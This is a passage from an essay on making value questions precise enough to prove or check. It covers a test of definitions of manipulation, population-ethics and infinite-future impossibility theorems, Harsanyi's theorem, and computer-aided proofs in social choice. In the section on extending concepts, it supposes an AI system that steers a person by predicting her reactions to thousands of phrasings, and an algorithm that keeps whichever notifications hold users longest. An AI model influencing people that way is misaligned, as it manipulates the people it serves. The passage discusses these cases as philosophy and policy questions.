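| He makes her feel guilty about moving out, though he thinks she has no reason to. | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| He nags her every day until she agrees to stay. | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
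| He shows her accurate but horrifying photographs of crash injuries so that she stops texting while driving. | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| He is usually scruffy, but wears a suit when she interviews him for a job so that she will think he is always tidy. | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

The verification criterion has three parts. A definition passes if:

1. it matches every agreed verdict, or comes with a reason for changing the verdict that the people who gave it accept;
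2. it has at most 50 words and doesn't use words such as "improper", which call for the same judgement as "manipulation" itself;
3. two people who separately apply it to 100 new cases agree with each other on at least 90 of them.

The word limit matters because anyone could otherwise pass the first part by listing the six cases with their verdicts.

The candidate gets four cases right and two wrong. Adding "or by wearing B down with pressure that falls short of coercion" would handle the nagging case. But the definition would then have two parts, and it is unclear why we should use one word for both. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests that both involve inducing mistakes. On his account, tricks give people faulty beliefs or feelings, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. This may not cover all nagging, since a parent who buys a teenager a phone to get some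 peace may have chosen sensibly.

The job interview example might depend on a fact researchers could check, which is what interviewers infer from a suit. If interviewers expect everyone to dress up and draw no conclusions from it, and Irving knows this, he can't be hoping to mislead Tonya. In that case the example describes something that rarely happens, and people may be judging the ordinary version instead. If interviewers do infer tidiness, either the definition or the verdict has to change, and only argument can show which.

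Other parts of the question are matters for proof. Suppose Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving is an interrogator who tricks her into revealing where it is. These three statements are inconsistent:

- Irving manipulates Tonya.
- Manipulation is always wrong.
- Irving does nothing wrong.

A computer can verify the inconsistency but can't determine which statement we should drop. Most philosophers would drop the second. They could say that manipulation is always wrong to some extent but that saving lives can outweigh this, or that manipulation is only usually wrong.

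It is harder to check whether a good definition exists at all. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argues that manipulation involves features such as deception, pressure and playing on irrational impulses, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Six cases can't prove her right, because some definition will always fit six cases. If people tried hundreds of short definitions and all failed, that would be evidence for her view.

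The statement also leaves out a good deal:

- why manipulation is wrong, when it is
- how manipulation differs in degree, since the rule only returns one of two answers
- whether it matters that the target is poor, desperate or dependent on the person who influences her
- how to treat someone who changes a situation and not a mind, like a man who fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, so that hospital rules force a psychiatrist who isn't fooled to admit him
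- how to treat influence that nobody intends

The candidate definition's most pressing omission is unintended influence. For example, an algorithm might try out thousands of notifications and keep whichever ones make people stay longest on a website. The definition doesn't cover this, because nobody planned the result and the algorithm may not assess which beliefs are warranted. Klenk's own definition probably does, since he thinks manipulators disregard whether their methods reveal reasons to the target. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a weaker notion of intent, under which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds incentives, covertness and harm to intent, and describes how engineers can work out a system's incentives from a diagram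 of causes and effects. That makes one part of the question easier to check, but people still have to argue about whether incentives are enough.

Lawmakers can't wait for the argument to finish, and the EU has already banned manipulative AI techniques. The ban applies even without intent to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises the Commission's guidelines, under which a system probably engages in lawful persuasion if it operates transparently, makes free and informed consent easier and complies with the relevant laws. This test looks easier to check than "not manipulative", but it may be circular. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, so a judge may have to recognise manipulation to decide whether somebody consented freely.

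Some philosophers think the search for a definition of manipulation is unnecessary. Anne Barnhill argues that in much of applied ethics it is more useful to identify the feature that made people suspicious and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. This is a fair objection to the candidate definition, but not to precise statements in general. "May a surgeon choose the wording that makes patients more likely to agree?" is narrower than "What is manipulation?", and people can state it more precisely.

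### Whether there is one right way to extend a concept

All six test cases involve ordinary people using ordinary tactics. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that have to apply our concepts to situations we have never faced. He thinks that in many such cases there may be no objectively correct way to apply them. We may still care a great deal how AI systems do it, because one way of extending the concept is in some sense ours. We also don't understand our own way very well, and it is probably complicated and dependent on accidents of human psychology.

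Manipulation is his main example. Very capable AIs will be able to predict and control how people respond far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers. They often won't be able to ask us which kinds of influence are acceptable, because the case may be too complicated for people to understand or there may not be time. They may also know which answer each way of asking will produce, so they can't ask without steering people.

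If Carlsmith is right, test cases may record a human practice rather than an independent truth, and that record may contain too little to settle new cases. Suppose an AI system tells Tonya only true and relevant things, but chooses their order by predicting how she would react to thousands of versions. Under the candidate definition, this isn't manipulation if the system considers all her resulting beliefs and feelings warranted. Someone could add a clause that counts any influence as manipulation if it is based on predictions the target could neither make nor notice. Irving makes no such predictions, so the clause changes none of the results in the table. The six cases therefore give us no reason to prefer the definition with or without the clause.

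Carlsmith's argument rests on what seems plausible to him, and he leaves open that there is a correct way to do all of this. He also doesn't think every concept has to be perfect. An AI with a slightly different idea of honesty from ours might still behave honestly in the cases that matter. Often, the stranger a case is, the less it matters how we classify it. He still worries about manipulation, because strange cases may be common there and the stakes very high.

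Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can treat the verdicts in the table as evidence. But everyone who agreed on a verdict may share the same prejudice, so realists have good reason to want a criterion that lets a strong argument overturn it. One commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* goes further and suspects it would be a mistake to define good philosophy for AIs as reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. The commenter cites critiques of the method by Peter Singer, Jeff McMahan and others.

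Anti-realists deny that there are such independent truths. They can treat the verdicts as a record of what some group of people cares about, and a definition that fits the verdicts as a short description of those concerns. Carlsmith's argument does little to weaken this project, but it makes whose verdicts they are important. In another comment on the essay, Dai points out that philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, even within one tradition. Dai sees two options and finds neither acceptable. People could impose their own tradition on everyone else, or AIs could somehow reproduce the whole range of human philosophies or a compromise between them.

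Realists and anti-realists can still use the same statement. The three claims about the interrogator are inconsistent on either view, and the definition fails on the same two cases. When a definition and a verdict conflict, a realist asks which is true and an anti-realist asks which people would give up on reflection, but both look for overlooked facts, biases and bad analogies. They differ more over the new cases. A realist might accept that an AI had discovered something about manipulation that no human would ever endorse, while an anti-realist would probably say the AI had changed the concept. Authors can make the statement more useful to both by recording who gave each verdict and why, and by keeping separate lists where groups disagree, so that a definition can pass for one group and fail for another.

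## Value questions that were stated exactly and then settled by proof

People were proving theorems about value questions long before AI could help, so the proposal already has a human track record. In population ethics, the ethics of the far future and the debate over utilitarianism, people replaced an old question with exact conditions and then proved what follows from them. All three proofs are old enough that we can also see what happened to the original questions.

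### How good a larger population is

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit looked for a general way to decide whether a small population of people who live very well is better than a much larger one of people who live less well. He hoped for a theory, which he called Theory X, that would fit our convictions about particular cases, but he didn't find one. The obvious candidate, adding up everyone's welfare, implies that for any population of very happy people, some enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

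Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, turned the search into an exact question by asking for a complete and transitive ranking of all possible populations that depends only on their members' welfare. Complete means that, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. Transitive means that if B is better than C and C is better than D, then B is better than D. People with positive welfare have lives worth living, and people with negative welfare have lives worse than nothing.

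A small derivation shows how quickly reasonable principles cause trouble. Take three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 people at 10 and 100 people at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 people at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Two principles are enough to compare them:

- **Mere addition.** If we add people whose lives are worth living and nobody else's welfare changes, the new population is not worse.
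- **Non-anti-egalitarianism.** A perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The argument then has three steps:

1. A+ is A with 100 extra people at 4, so it is not worse than A. Because the ranking is complete, A+ is at least as good as A.
2. B is equal, has as many people as A+ and has a higher average, so B is better than A+.
3. By transitivity, B is better than A.

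Perhaps that is acceptable, since 8 is not far below 10. But we can do the same to B by adding 200 people at 3.2 and then moving to a population of 400 people at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by a fifth, so after *n* rounds there are 100 × 2ⁿ people at 10 × 0.8ⁿ. After 20 rounds, there are about 105 million people at about 0.12, and by transitivity, this population is better than the original 100 people at 10. The same argument works for a happier starting population if we add more rounds, so it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

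One enormous round would reach the same conclusion, because mere addition sets no limit on how many people we add, but the repeated version is harder to reject. In a referee report on Arrhenius's paper, Parfit wrote that most people easily believe A+ is worse than A when the extra people have lives only just worth living. Here, the extra people live fairly well in the early rounds, and in the later rounds, when they no longer do, everyone else's lives have also fallen below that level.

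Many authors responded by giving up mere addition. Arrhenius gives it up too, and proves that the trouble remains. His theorem states that no ranking can meet these six conditions together:

- **Dominance.** If two populations have the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
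- **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number *n*, adding *n* very happy people and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
- **No Repugnant Conclusion.**
- **No Sadistic Conclusion.** It is never better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** An unequal population is never better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with a higher average.

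Every theory therefore breaks at least one of them:

| Theory | Value of a population | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of everyone's welfare | No Repugnant Conclusion |
| Yew-Kwang Ng's theory X′ | Average welfare, times a number that grows ever more slowly with population size | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| Theodore Sider's principle GV | A sum in which the happiest person counts fully and each less happy person counts for less | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
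| Critical-level utilitarianism | The sum after subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| Maximin | The welfare of the worst-off person | Minimal non-extreme priority |

Simple examples show how both formulas fail. Suppose one person has welfare 100, and in Ng's formula each extra person counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the formula ranks adding the unhappy person higher. With the same 90 percent in Sider's formula, two people at 10 score 19. If one has 11.9 and the other 8, they score 19.1, although their total welfare is lower and less equally shared. Sider rejected his own formula for this reason, but wrote in 1991 that perhaps a satisfactory compromise was "just around the bend".

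Arrhenius's proof ends that hope, at least for theories that meet his assumptions. It is easier to follow with invented numbers. Let 100 stand for very high welfare and let 1 to 4 stand for lives barely worth living. Suppose 100 people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 4 or below, since avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion guarantees some such population. Suppose also that the number *n* in the priority condition is 10. Now compare five worlds:

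1. 11,110 people at 2
2. 110 people at 100 and 11,000 people at 1
3. 110 people at 100 and one person at −1
4. 100 people at 100 and 11 people at 4
5. 100 people at 100 and 11,010 people at 3

World 1 is at least as good as World 2, because everyone in it is equally well off and the average is slightly higher. World 2 is at least as good as World 3, because otherwise it would be better to add one person with a bad life than 11,000 people with lives worth living. World 3 is at least as good as World 4 by the priority condition.

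World 4 is at least as good as World 5. The 100 happy people alone are at least as good as 11,110 people at 4, who are at least as good as World 5 because it is unequal and has a lower average. So adding the 11,010 people at 3 to the 100 happy people is no improvement. If adding the 11 people at 4 instead isn't bad, World 4 is at least as good as World 5. If it is bad, the addition condition makes adding the 11,010 people at 3 at least as bad, so the conclusion still holds.

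But World 5 is better than World 1, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off. Together, these comparisons imply that World 5 is better than itself, which is impossible.

Philosophers disagree about which condition to drop. Some accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and others have since argued that requiring theories to avoid it was a mistake. One could also reject the proof's assumption that every two populations can be compared. Arrhenius replies that anyone who thinks only welfare matters must explain in terms of welfare why two populations can't be compared. He also has a theorem that doesn't need the assumption.

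Later versions leave fewer ways to avoid the impossibility result. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker condition, so even people who accept that conclusion may face a conflict. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* isolates the principle that, for any number of people at one welfare level, some number of people at a slightly lower level is at least as good. Few people would object to one such trade of quality for quantity, but repeated trades, together with a principle about equality and dominance, lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

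### How to rank futures that never end

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Weighting them equally becomes difficult if there will always be another generation. A future in which everyone has welfare 1 and one in which everyone has welfare 2 both add up to infinity, so comparing totals doesn't show that the happier future is better.

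Using the infinite lists of generations' welfare described earlier, economists looked for a complete and transitive ranking that meets two conditions:

- **Equal treatment.** Rearranging the welfare of finitely many generations makes no difference.
- **Weak Pareto.** If every generation is better off in one future than in another, that future is better.

The word "finitely" matters because extending equal treatment to infinite reshuffles would contradict the rule that raising a single generation from 0 to 1 always improves the future. Suppose welfare is either 0 or 1, and compare (0, 1, 0, 1, …) with (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). The lists differ only in the first generation, which has 0 in the first list and 1 in the second, so the rule ranks the second higher. But both contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so an infinite reshuffle turns either into the other, and equal treatment would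 make them tie.

The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking with both properties exists. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003; a version circulated in 1997) that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly, meaning without "the axiom of choice or similar contrivances".

The axiom of choice is about making infinitely many selections at once. Bertrand Russell illustrated it with shoes and socks. Given infinitely many pairs of shoes, we can specify one shoe from every pair with the rule "take the left one". The two socks in a pair are alike, so no such rule is available, and we need the axiom to guarantee that a selection exists.

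Svensson's ranking needs the axiom of choice for much the same reason. He began with a partial ranking: one future is better than another if, after a finite reshuffle, no generation is worse off and at least one is better off. This leaves many pairs undecided, such as (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). A further theorem guarantees that there is a consistent way to decide all the remaining pairs, but its proof uses the axiom and gives no rule for deciding them.

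Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, confirmed the conjecture. He showed that any complete ranking with both properties produces a non-measurable set, a set so irregular that nobody can consistently assign it a size or a probability. The argument starts by assuming the opposite. Suppose we draw the welfare of every generation at random between 0 and 1, and the ranking is regular enough for us to talk about probabilities:

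1. Because finite reshuffles make no difference, a standard theorem implies that the chance that one random future is better than another is either 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, each of two random futures has the same chance of being the better one. They can't both be better, so the chance is 0 and they almost certainly tie.
3. It follows that almost all futures tie with some particular future, which we can call F.
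4. Now take a collection of futures that has more than half of the total probability and leaves room to raise every generation's welfare slightly. Almost all of these futures tie with F, and by weak Pareto their improved versions are better than F.
5. The originals that tie with F and their improved versions therefore don't overlap. But each group has more than half of the probability, which is impossible.

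Robert Solovay had already described a version of mathematics, without the full axiom of choice, in which every set of real numbers is measurable and most ordinary mathematics still works. No such ranking exists in that version, so proving that one exists takes more than the usual weaker axioms. Zame also showed that nobody can define a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it has both properties.

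Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved a similar result by a different method. His proof covers futures in which each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1, and it uses a stronger Pareto condition that counts a gain for infinitely many generations as an improvement. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a non-constructive proof to the news that a treasure exists somewhere, and adds that in this case we know nobody will ever find it.

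This case comes closest to the proposal, because Fleurbaey and Michel wrote down the question and the form of the answer, and other people supplied the proof. Their statement wasn't quite finished, though. "Similar contrivances" is vague, and Zame had to give "explicitly described" a formal meaning before he could prove anything about it. The question was also passed on through personal contact, not publication alone, since Lauwers thanks Fleurbaey for guiding him into the problem in 1996.

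A published proof can also contain a mistake that goes uncorrected for years. Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* began with a theorem that any ranking which treats generations equally leaves almost all pairs of futures without a strict ranking. In 2025, 18 years after the paper was published, a correction by Greinecker and Nielsen gave a counterexample. Zame had assumed that combining two sets that are negligible in a certain sense gives another negligible set, which is true of measurable sets but not of all sets. His proof of the conjecture survives because it uses that step only for sets already assumed to be measurable.

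The answer depends on the possible levels of welfare, which Ramsey's question doesn't specify. In *Fleurbaey-Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order*, Ram Sewak Dubey showed that the impossibility holds exactly when those levels include a set ordered like the positive and negative whole numbers, with no lowest and no highest member. The fractions …, ¼, ⅓, ½, ⅔, ¾, … are such a set, so the impossibility applies if welfare can take any value between 0 and 1. If welfare can take only 100 values, an explicit ranking exists.

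However, an explicit ranking can meet the stated conditions without answering the question behind them. Zame points out that when welfare is always 0 or 1, a very simple ranking meets both conditions. It puts the future in which everyone has 1 first and treats all other futures as tied, so a future in which only one generation suffers ranks no higher than one in which every generation does. Requiring that a gain for even one generation counts would exclude this ranking, but then the impossibility result applies again.

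Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, found a better ranking. Their Pareto condition also applies when finitely many generations gain nothing, provided that nobody loses, and they show that this requires no further restriction on welfare levels. If the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their ranking favours the future with fewer generations at level 1. If both futures have the same finite number at level 1, it compares level 2, and so on upwards. But few people would want a government to plan by this ranking. It puts (1, 2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 3, 3, 3, …), because only one generation is at level 1, even though infinitely many generations are worse off. It also ranks (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 3, 1, 3, …) equally, because both have infinitely many generations at level 1.

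People who want a more sensible ranking can give up completeness. The well-known overtaking rule compares running totals and favours a future whose total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. It ranks 2 forever above 1 forever, as it should, but it doesn't rank (1, 0, 1, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the lead keeps returning to zero. Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024) survey such rules in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, along with core rankings. A core ranking leaves some comparisons open, but every acceptable ranking must agree with it on the rest.

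Other researchers have continued toward pure mathematics. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020), for example, shows that these rankings need strictly more of the axiom of choice than the irregular sets that Zame and Lauwers found do. This answers a precisely stated question, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone decide what we owe to later generations.

### Whether overall good is a sum

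Utilitarians hold that the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up well-being but never explained why, and that John Stuart Mill said little more. Someone could agree that only well-being matters and still think that gains to the worst off should count for more.

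In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a proof that relied on earlier work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. They had shown that if a person's ranking of lotteries follows a few rules, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the person's ranking matches the lotteries' average utilities. For example, suppose Ana's worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a quiet holiday and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.8.

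Harsanyi's theorem covers a fixed group of people and has three conditions:

- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern rules.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall follows the same rules.
- If a lottery is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

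These assumptions imply that the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities. If two lotteries are equally good for every person, they must be equally good overall, so overall utility can depend only on individual utilities. When we mix two lotteries by tossing a coin, everyone's utility is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, and overall utility must be too. With a few details filled in, one can show that only a weighted sum behaves this way for all mixtures.

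People can reject the conditions. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a medicine, but there is only one dose. If Ana getting it and Ben getting it are equally good overall, the conditions imply that tossing a coin for the dose is exactly as good as giving it to Ana. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. Peter Diamond made an objection of this kind in 1967.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later formalized. Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism. The utility numbers represent how people rank risks, and the theorem doesn't show that they also measure how well people's lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen as saying that the result is not utilitarianism "as such", only linearity.

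Suppose, for example, that we could measure well-being directly, and that each person's utility is its square root, which makes them cautious about risk. One policy gives Ana and Ben 9 units of well-being each, and another gives Ana 25 and Ben 0. A utilitarian chooses the unequal policy, because its total well-being is 25 rather than 18. But Harsanyi's formula adds up utility, which is 3 + 3 = 6 under the equal policy and 5 + 0 = 5 under the unequal one, so it ranks the equal policy higher. All his conditions hold, and the result is a view that favours the worse off, which he wanted to rule out.

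Even the addition depends partly on notation. If we replace each utility *u* with 2ᵘ, so that 2 and 3 become 4 and 8, multiplying the new numbers gives the same overall ranking as adding the original ones. The original numbers are convenient because, under von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, people rank lotteries by the average of these numbers. Weymark argued that this convenience isn't a reason to think the numbers measure welfare.

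Another problem is that the theorem supports a weighted sum at most, so equal weights need a separate argument. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities by ten, they still describe her ranking of lotteries correctly, but she counts ten times as much in the sum. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on the main point, accepts this criticism.

Defenders have tried several ways to link utility to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin add the premise that a classical utilitarian's ranking of riskless outcomes by total well-being can be extended to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that the well-being numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. But the premise rules out the square-root example, so anyone who thinks that caution about risk need not reflect well-being has good reason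 to reject it. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to answer Sen's criticism, not to show that utilitarianism is correct.

Greaves replies that Sen's complaint is about words. She tentatively holds that when Bentham and Mill wrote about well-being, nothing fixed whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Sen's independent measure didn't exist, and neither did the directly measurable units in the square-root example. Harsanyi was then right to choose one way of making the vague idea exact and see what followed. This is explication in Carnap's sense, and Sen's objection resembles Strawson's charge that replacing vague concepts with exact ones changes the subject.

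In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) considers another defence of Harsanyi's interpretation, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it succeeds.

### What the proofs left open

After all three proofs, as after the one about Mia and Leo's bicycle, people still had to decide which principles to believe. They also disagree about what the numbers in the conclusion of Harsanyi's theorem measure. Settling these questions has taken far longer than the proofs did. Zame confirmed Fleurbaey and Michel's conjecture four years after it appeared in a journal, while economists and philosophers were still arguing about Harsanyi's theorem after sixty years. An AI system that proved such theorems in an afternoon would therefore speed up the part that was already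 fastest, although finding conditions worth testing also takes skill, and AI might help with that too.

The proofs achieved a good deal. Six conditions can be accepted or rejected in 64 combinations, and Arrhenius's theorem directly rules out only the one that accepts all six, but that is the one people were looking for. Before 2000, Sider could reasonably hope to find a better formula, but anyone who now proposes a complete ranking of populations knows that it has a serious drawback and can be asked to name it.

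People who assign probabilities to moral claims can calculate the change. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of each of Arrhenius's six conditions and certain that the ranking should be complete and transitive. Since at least one condition is false, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100 percent, but hers add up to only 60 percent. She has to lower her average confidence to at most five sixths, or about 83 percent. The theorem doesn't determine which condition should lose the most confidence.

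When a question includes a long list of attractive conditions, the answer is likely to be an impossibility theorem. People who state value questions precisely could prepare for this by writing down which conditions they would give up first, and why. A proof of impossibility would then point towards a particular conclusion. They might still change their minds when they see the proof, but readers could ask what new reason they had.

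The remaining disagreement may not always affect what anyone should do. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that we may not need a theory of population ethics to choose a climate policy, because all the rival theories may recommend the same policy given the actual facts about climate change. If so, a government could act on the recommendation without knowing which of the six conditions is false.

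## Computer searches and machine-checked proofs in ethics

Arrhenius, Harsanyi and Zame worked out their proofs by hand. But once people have written down exact conditions, a computer can search for conflicts between them or check a proof line by line, and researchers have done both. Most of these results are in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

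### Arrow's theorem in under a second

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that takes every voter's ranking of some options and returns one ranking for the whole group. He wanted it to meet three conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
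- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose ranking always becomes the group's ranking.

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all three if there are at least two voters and three options.

Independence is the condition that familiar voting rules tend to break. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. Three of them rank A first, B second and C last. The other two rank B first, C second and A last. B beats A 7 points to 6. If those two voters move C to the bottom of their ballots, A beats B 8 points to 7, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B.

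Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow's and other impossibility theorems*, split the proof between a person and a computer. The human part shows that a good rule for a large election would give us a good rule for a smaller one. We could use a rule for four voters with only three by counting one person's ballot twice. We could use a rule for four options with only three by putting a dummy option at the bottom of every ballot and ignoring it. Tang and Lin prove that, if we choose the voter and the dummy carefully, the smaller rule still meets Arrow's conditions. Repeating these steps would eventually give us a good rule for two voters and three options, so if no good rule exists for that case, none exists for any larger one.

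The small case is still too big to check by brute force. There are 6 ways to rank three options, so two voters can fill in their ballots in 36 ways, and there are 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin's program built up rules one output at a time and abandoned each attempt as soon as it broke unanimity or independence. In less than a second it found the only two rules that meet both conditions, and each makes a different voter the dictator.

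They also translated the problem into 106,354 short logical statements for a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to make all the statements true together or proves that there is none. That took less than a second too. The same approach worked for a 1970 theorem by Amartya Sen, which states that no rule can both respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over one choice each.

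Proving a known theorem again isn't a great achievement, and *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a review of this work, points out that some of the older proofs give more insight. The review gives more weight to a new theorem, which Tang and Lin found by having their program list every voting rule for a small election that meets a single condition, independence. Only 94 of the 10²⁸ possible rules do, few enough for them to read through. Two are dictatorships, two always reverse one voter's ranking, and the other 90 return at most two different rankings however people vote. Tang and Lin guessed that something similar holds for elections of any size, and proved it.

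This helps people choose which condition to give up. For example, they now know that dropping unanimity to keep independence would gain them almost nothing.

### A search through a million combinations

Tang and Lin still had to choose which conditions to test. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2011) automated that step as well. They studied how to rank sets of possible outcomes when we will get one outcome from the set but don't know which, or how likely each one is. They took 20 conditions from the literature and proved that, for conditions of a certain logical form, any conflict that arises with a few outcomes also arises with more, so a solver only had to check small cases. It checked about a million combinations, with up to eight outcomes, in roughly a day.

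The search produced 84 impossibility theorems. Each is minimal, meaning that if we remove any one of its conditions, the conflict disappears for that number of outcomes.

One of the 84 contradicts a published result. In 2000, three economists had announced that four of these conditions single out one particular ranking. Another economist noticed in 2003 that this ranking breaks one of the four, but didn't show that every other ranking does too. The proof takes a few lines. Call the outcomes a, b, c and d, from best to worst:

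1. Getting b for certain is better than getting either a or c, because we dislike uncertainty.
2. Adding the same outcome to two sets never reverses our preference between them. If we add d to both sides, {b, d} is at least as good as {a, c, d}.
3. A chance of something better is an improvement, so {c, d} is better than d alone. If we add a to both sides, {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}.
4. Improving the better of two outcomes improves the set, so {a, d} is better than {b, d}.
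5. From steps 3 and 4, {a, c, d} is better than {b, d}, which contradicts step 2.

Anyone can check this in a couple of minutes, but the opposite claim went uncorrected in print for three years. A computer search helps here because it tests combinations that nobody thinks to doubt.

Geist and Endriss had to read the list themselves to decide which theorems mattered. A few results were already known, and many were variations or direct consequences of others. One showed only that nobody can both always prefer and always avoid uncertainty. Some were new but dull, because they relied on half of a principle that nobody would accept without the other half. The search also missed a known theorem because its formal language couldn't express one of the theorem's conditions.

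### Choosing by lottery

Arrow's theorem covers rules that don't involve chance. A group could instead decide by lottery, using its members' rankings to set the odds. This is fairer in one respect, since when two people's favourites tie, the rule can give them equal odds instead of having to favour one.

Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016), in *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, asked whether a voting rule that turns voters' rankings into a lottery over the options can treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, be efficient, and be strategyproof. An efficient rule picks only Pareto optimal lotteries, and a strategyproof rule never lets anyone gain by lying about their ranking. They deliberately used weak versions of both conditions. A lie counts as a gain only if it benefits the liar however strongly they feel about each option, and efficiency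 uses a similar test for whether one lottery is better than another. Weaker conditions make an impossibility theorem stronger because there is less to object to.

One natural rule is to put the voters in a random order and let each in turn keep only their favourites among the remaining options. It meets every condition except efficiency. In one example with four voters, it gives options a and b a chance of 7/24 each and c and d 5/24 each, but a coin toss between a and b would be just as good for two of the voters and better for the other two.

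Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least four voters and four options, every rule breaks at least one of the conditions. This largely settled a question that other researchers had published in 2013. Their solver handles logic and also arithmetic, which they needed for the probabilities. It reduced the conflict to 94 constraints on 47 combinations of ballots. A bug in the program that wrote the constraints could have invalidated the result, so they translated the constraints back into a proof that they verified with Isabelle. They also give a version for human readers, which they admit is tedious to check. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) cites several other voting theorems for which other researchers have used solvers, including one about when people do better by not voting.

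Careful checking is worthwhile in this field because experts make mistakes. In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) list several published claims that were later disproved by counterexamples, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem. They built definitions in Lean that people can use to verify both impossibility theorems and the properties of a particular voting method. Being able to verify a method's properties matters for the proposal because someone who asks for a good rule would usually prefer one with proven properties to a proof that none exists.

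### Whole moral theories

Some researchers have tried to formalize a complete moral theory rather than a few conditions. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that everyone who acts is committed to a moral principle. Roughly, anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good. Pursuing any purpose requires some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard their own freedom and well-being as necessary and claim a right to them. They claim this right because they are agents, so they must grant it to all agents. The resulting principle is related to the golden rule.

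Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded this argument in Isabelle. Automated provers helped them find hidden problems in the argument. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the problems were minor and the two researchers fixed them.

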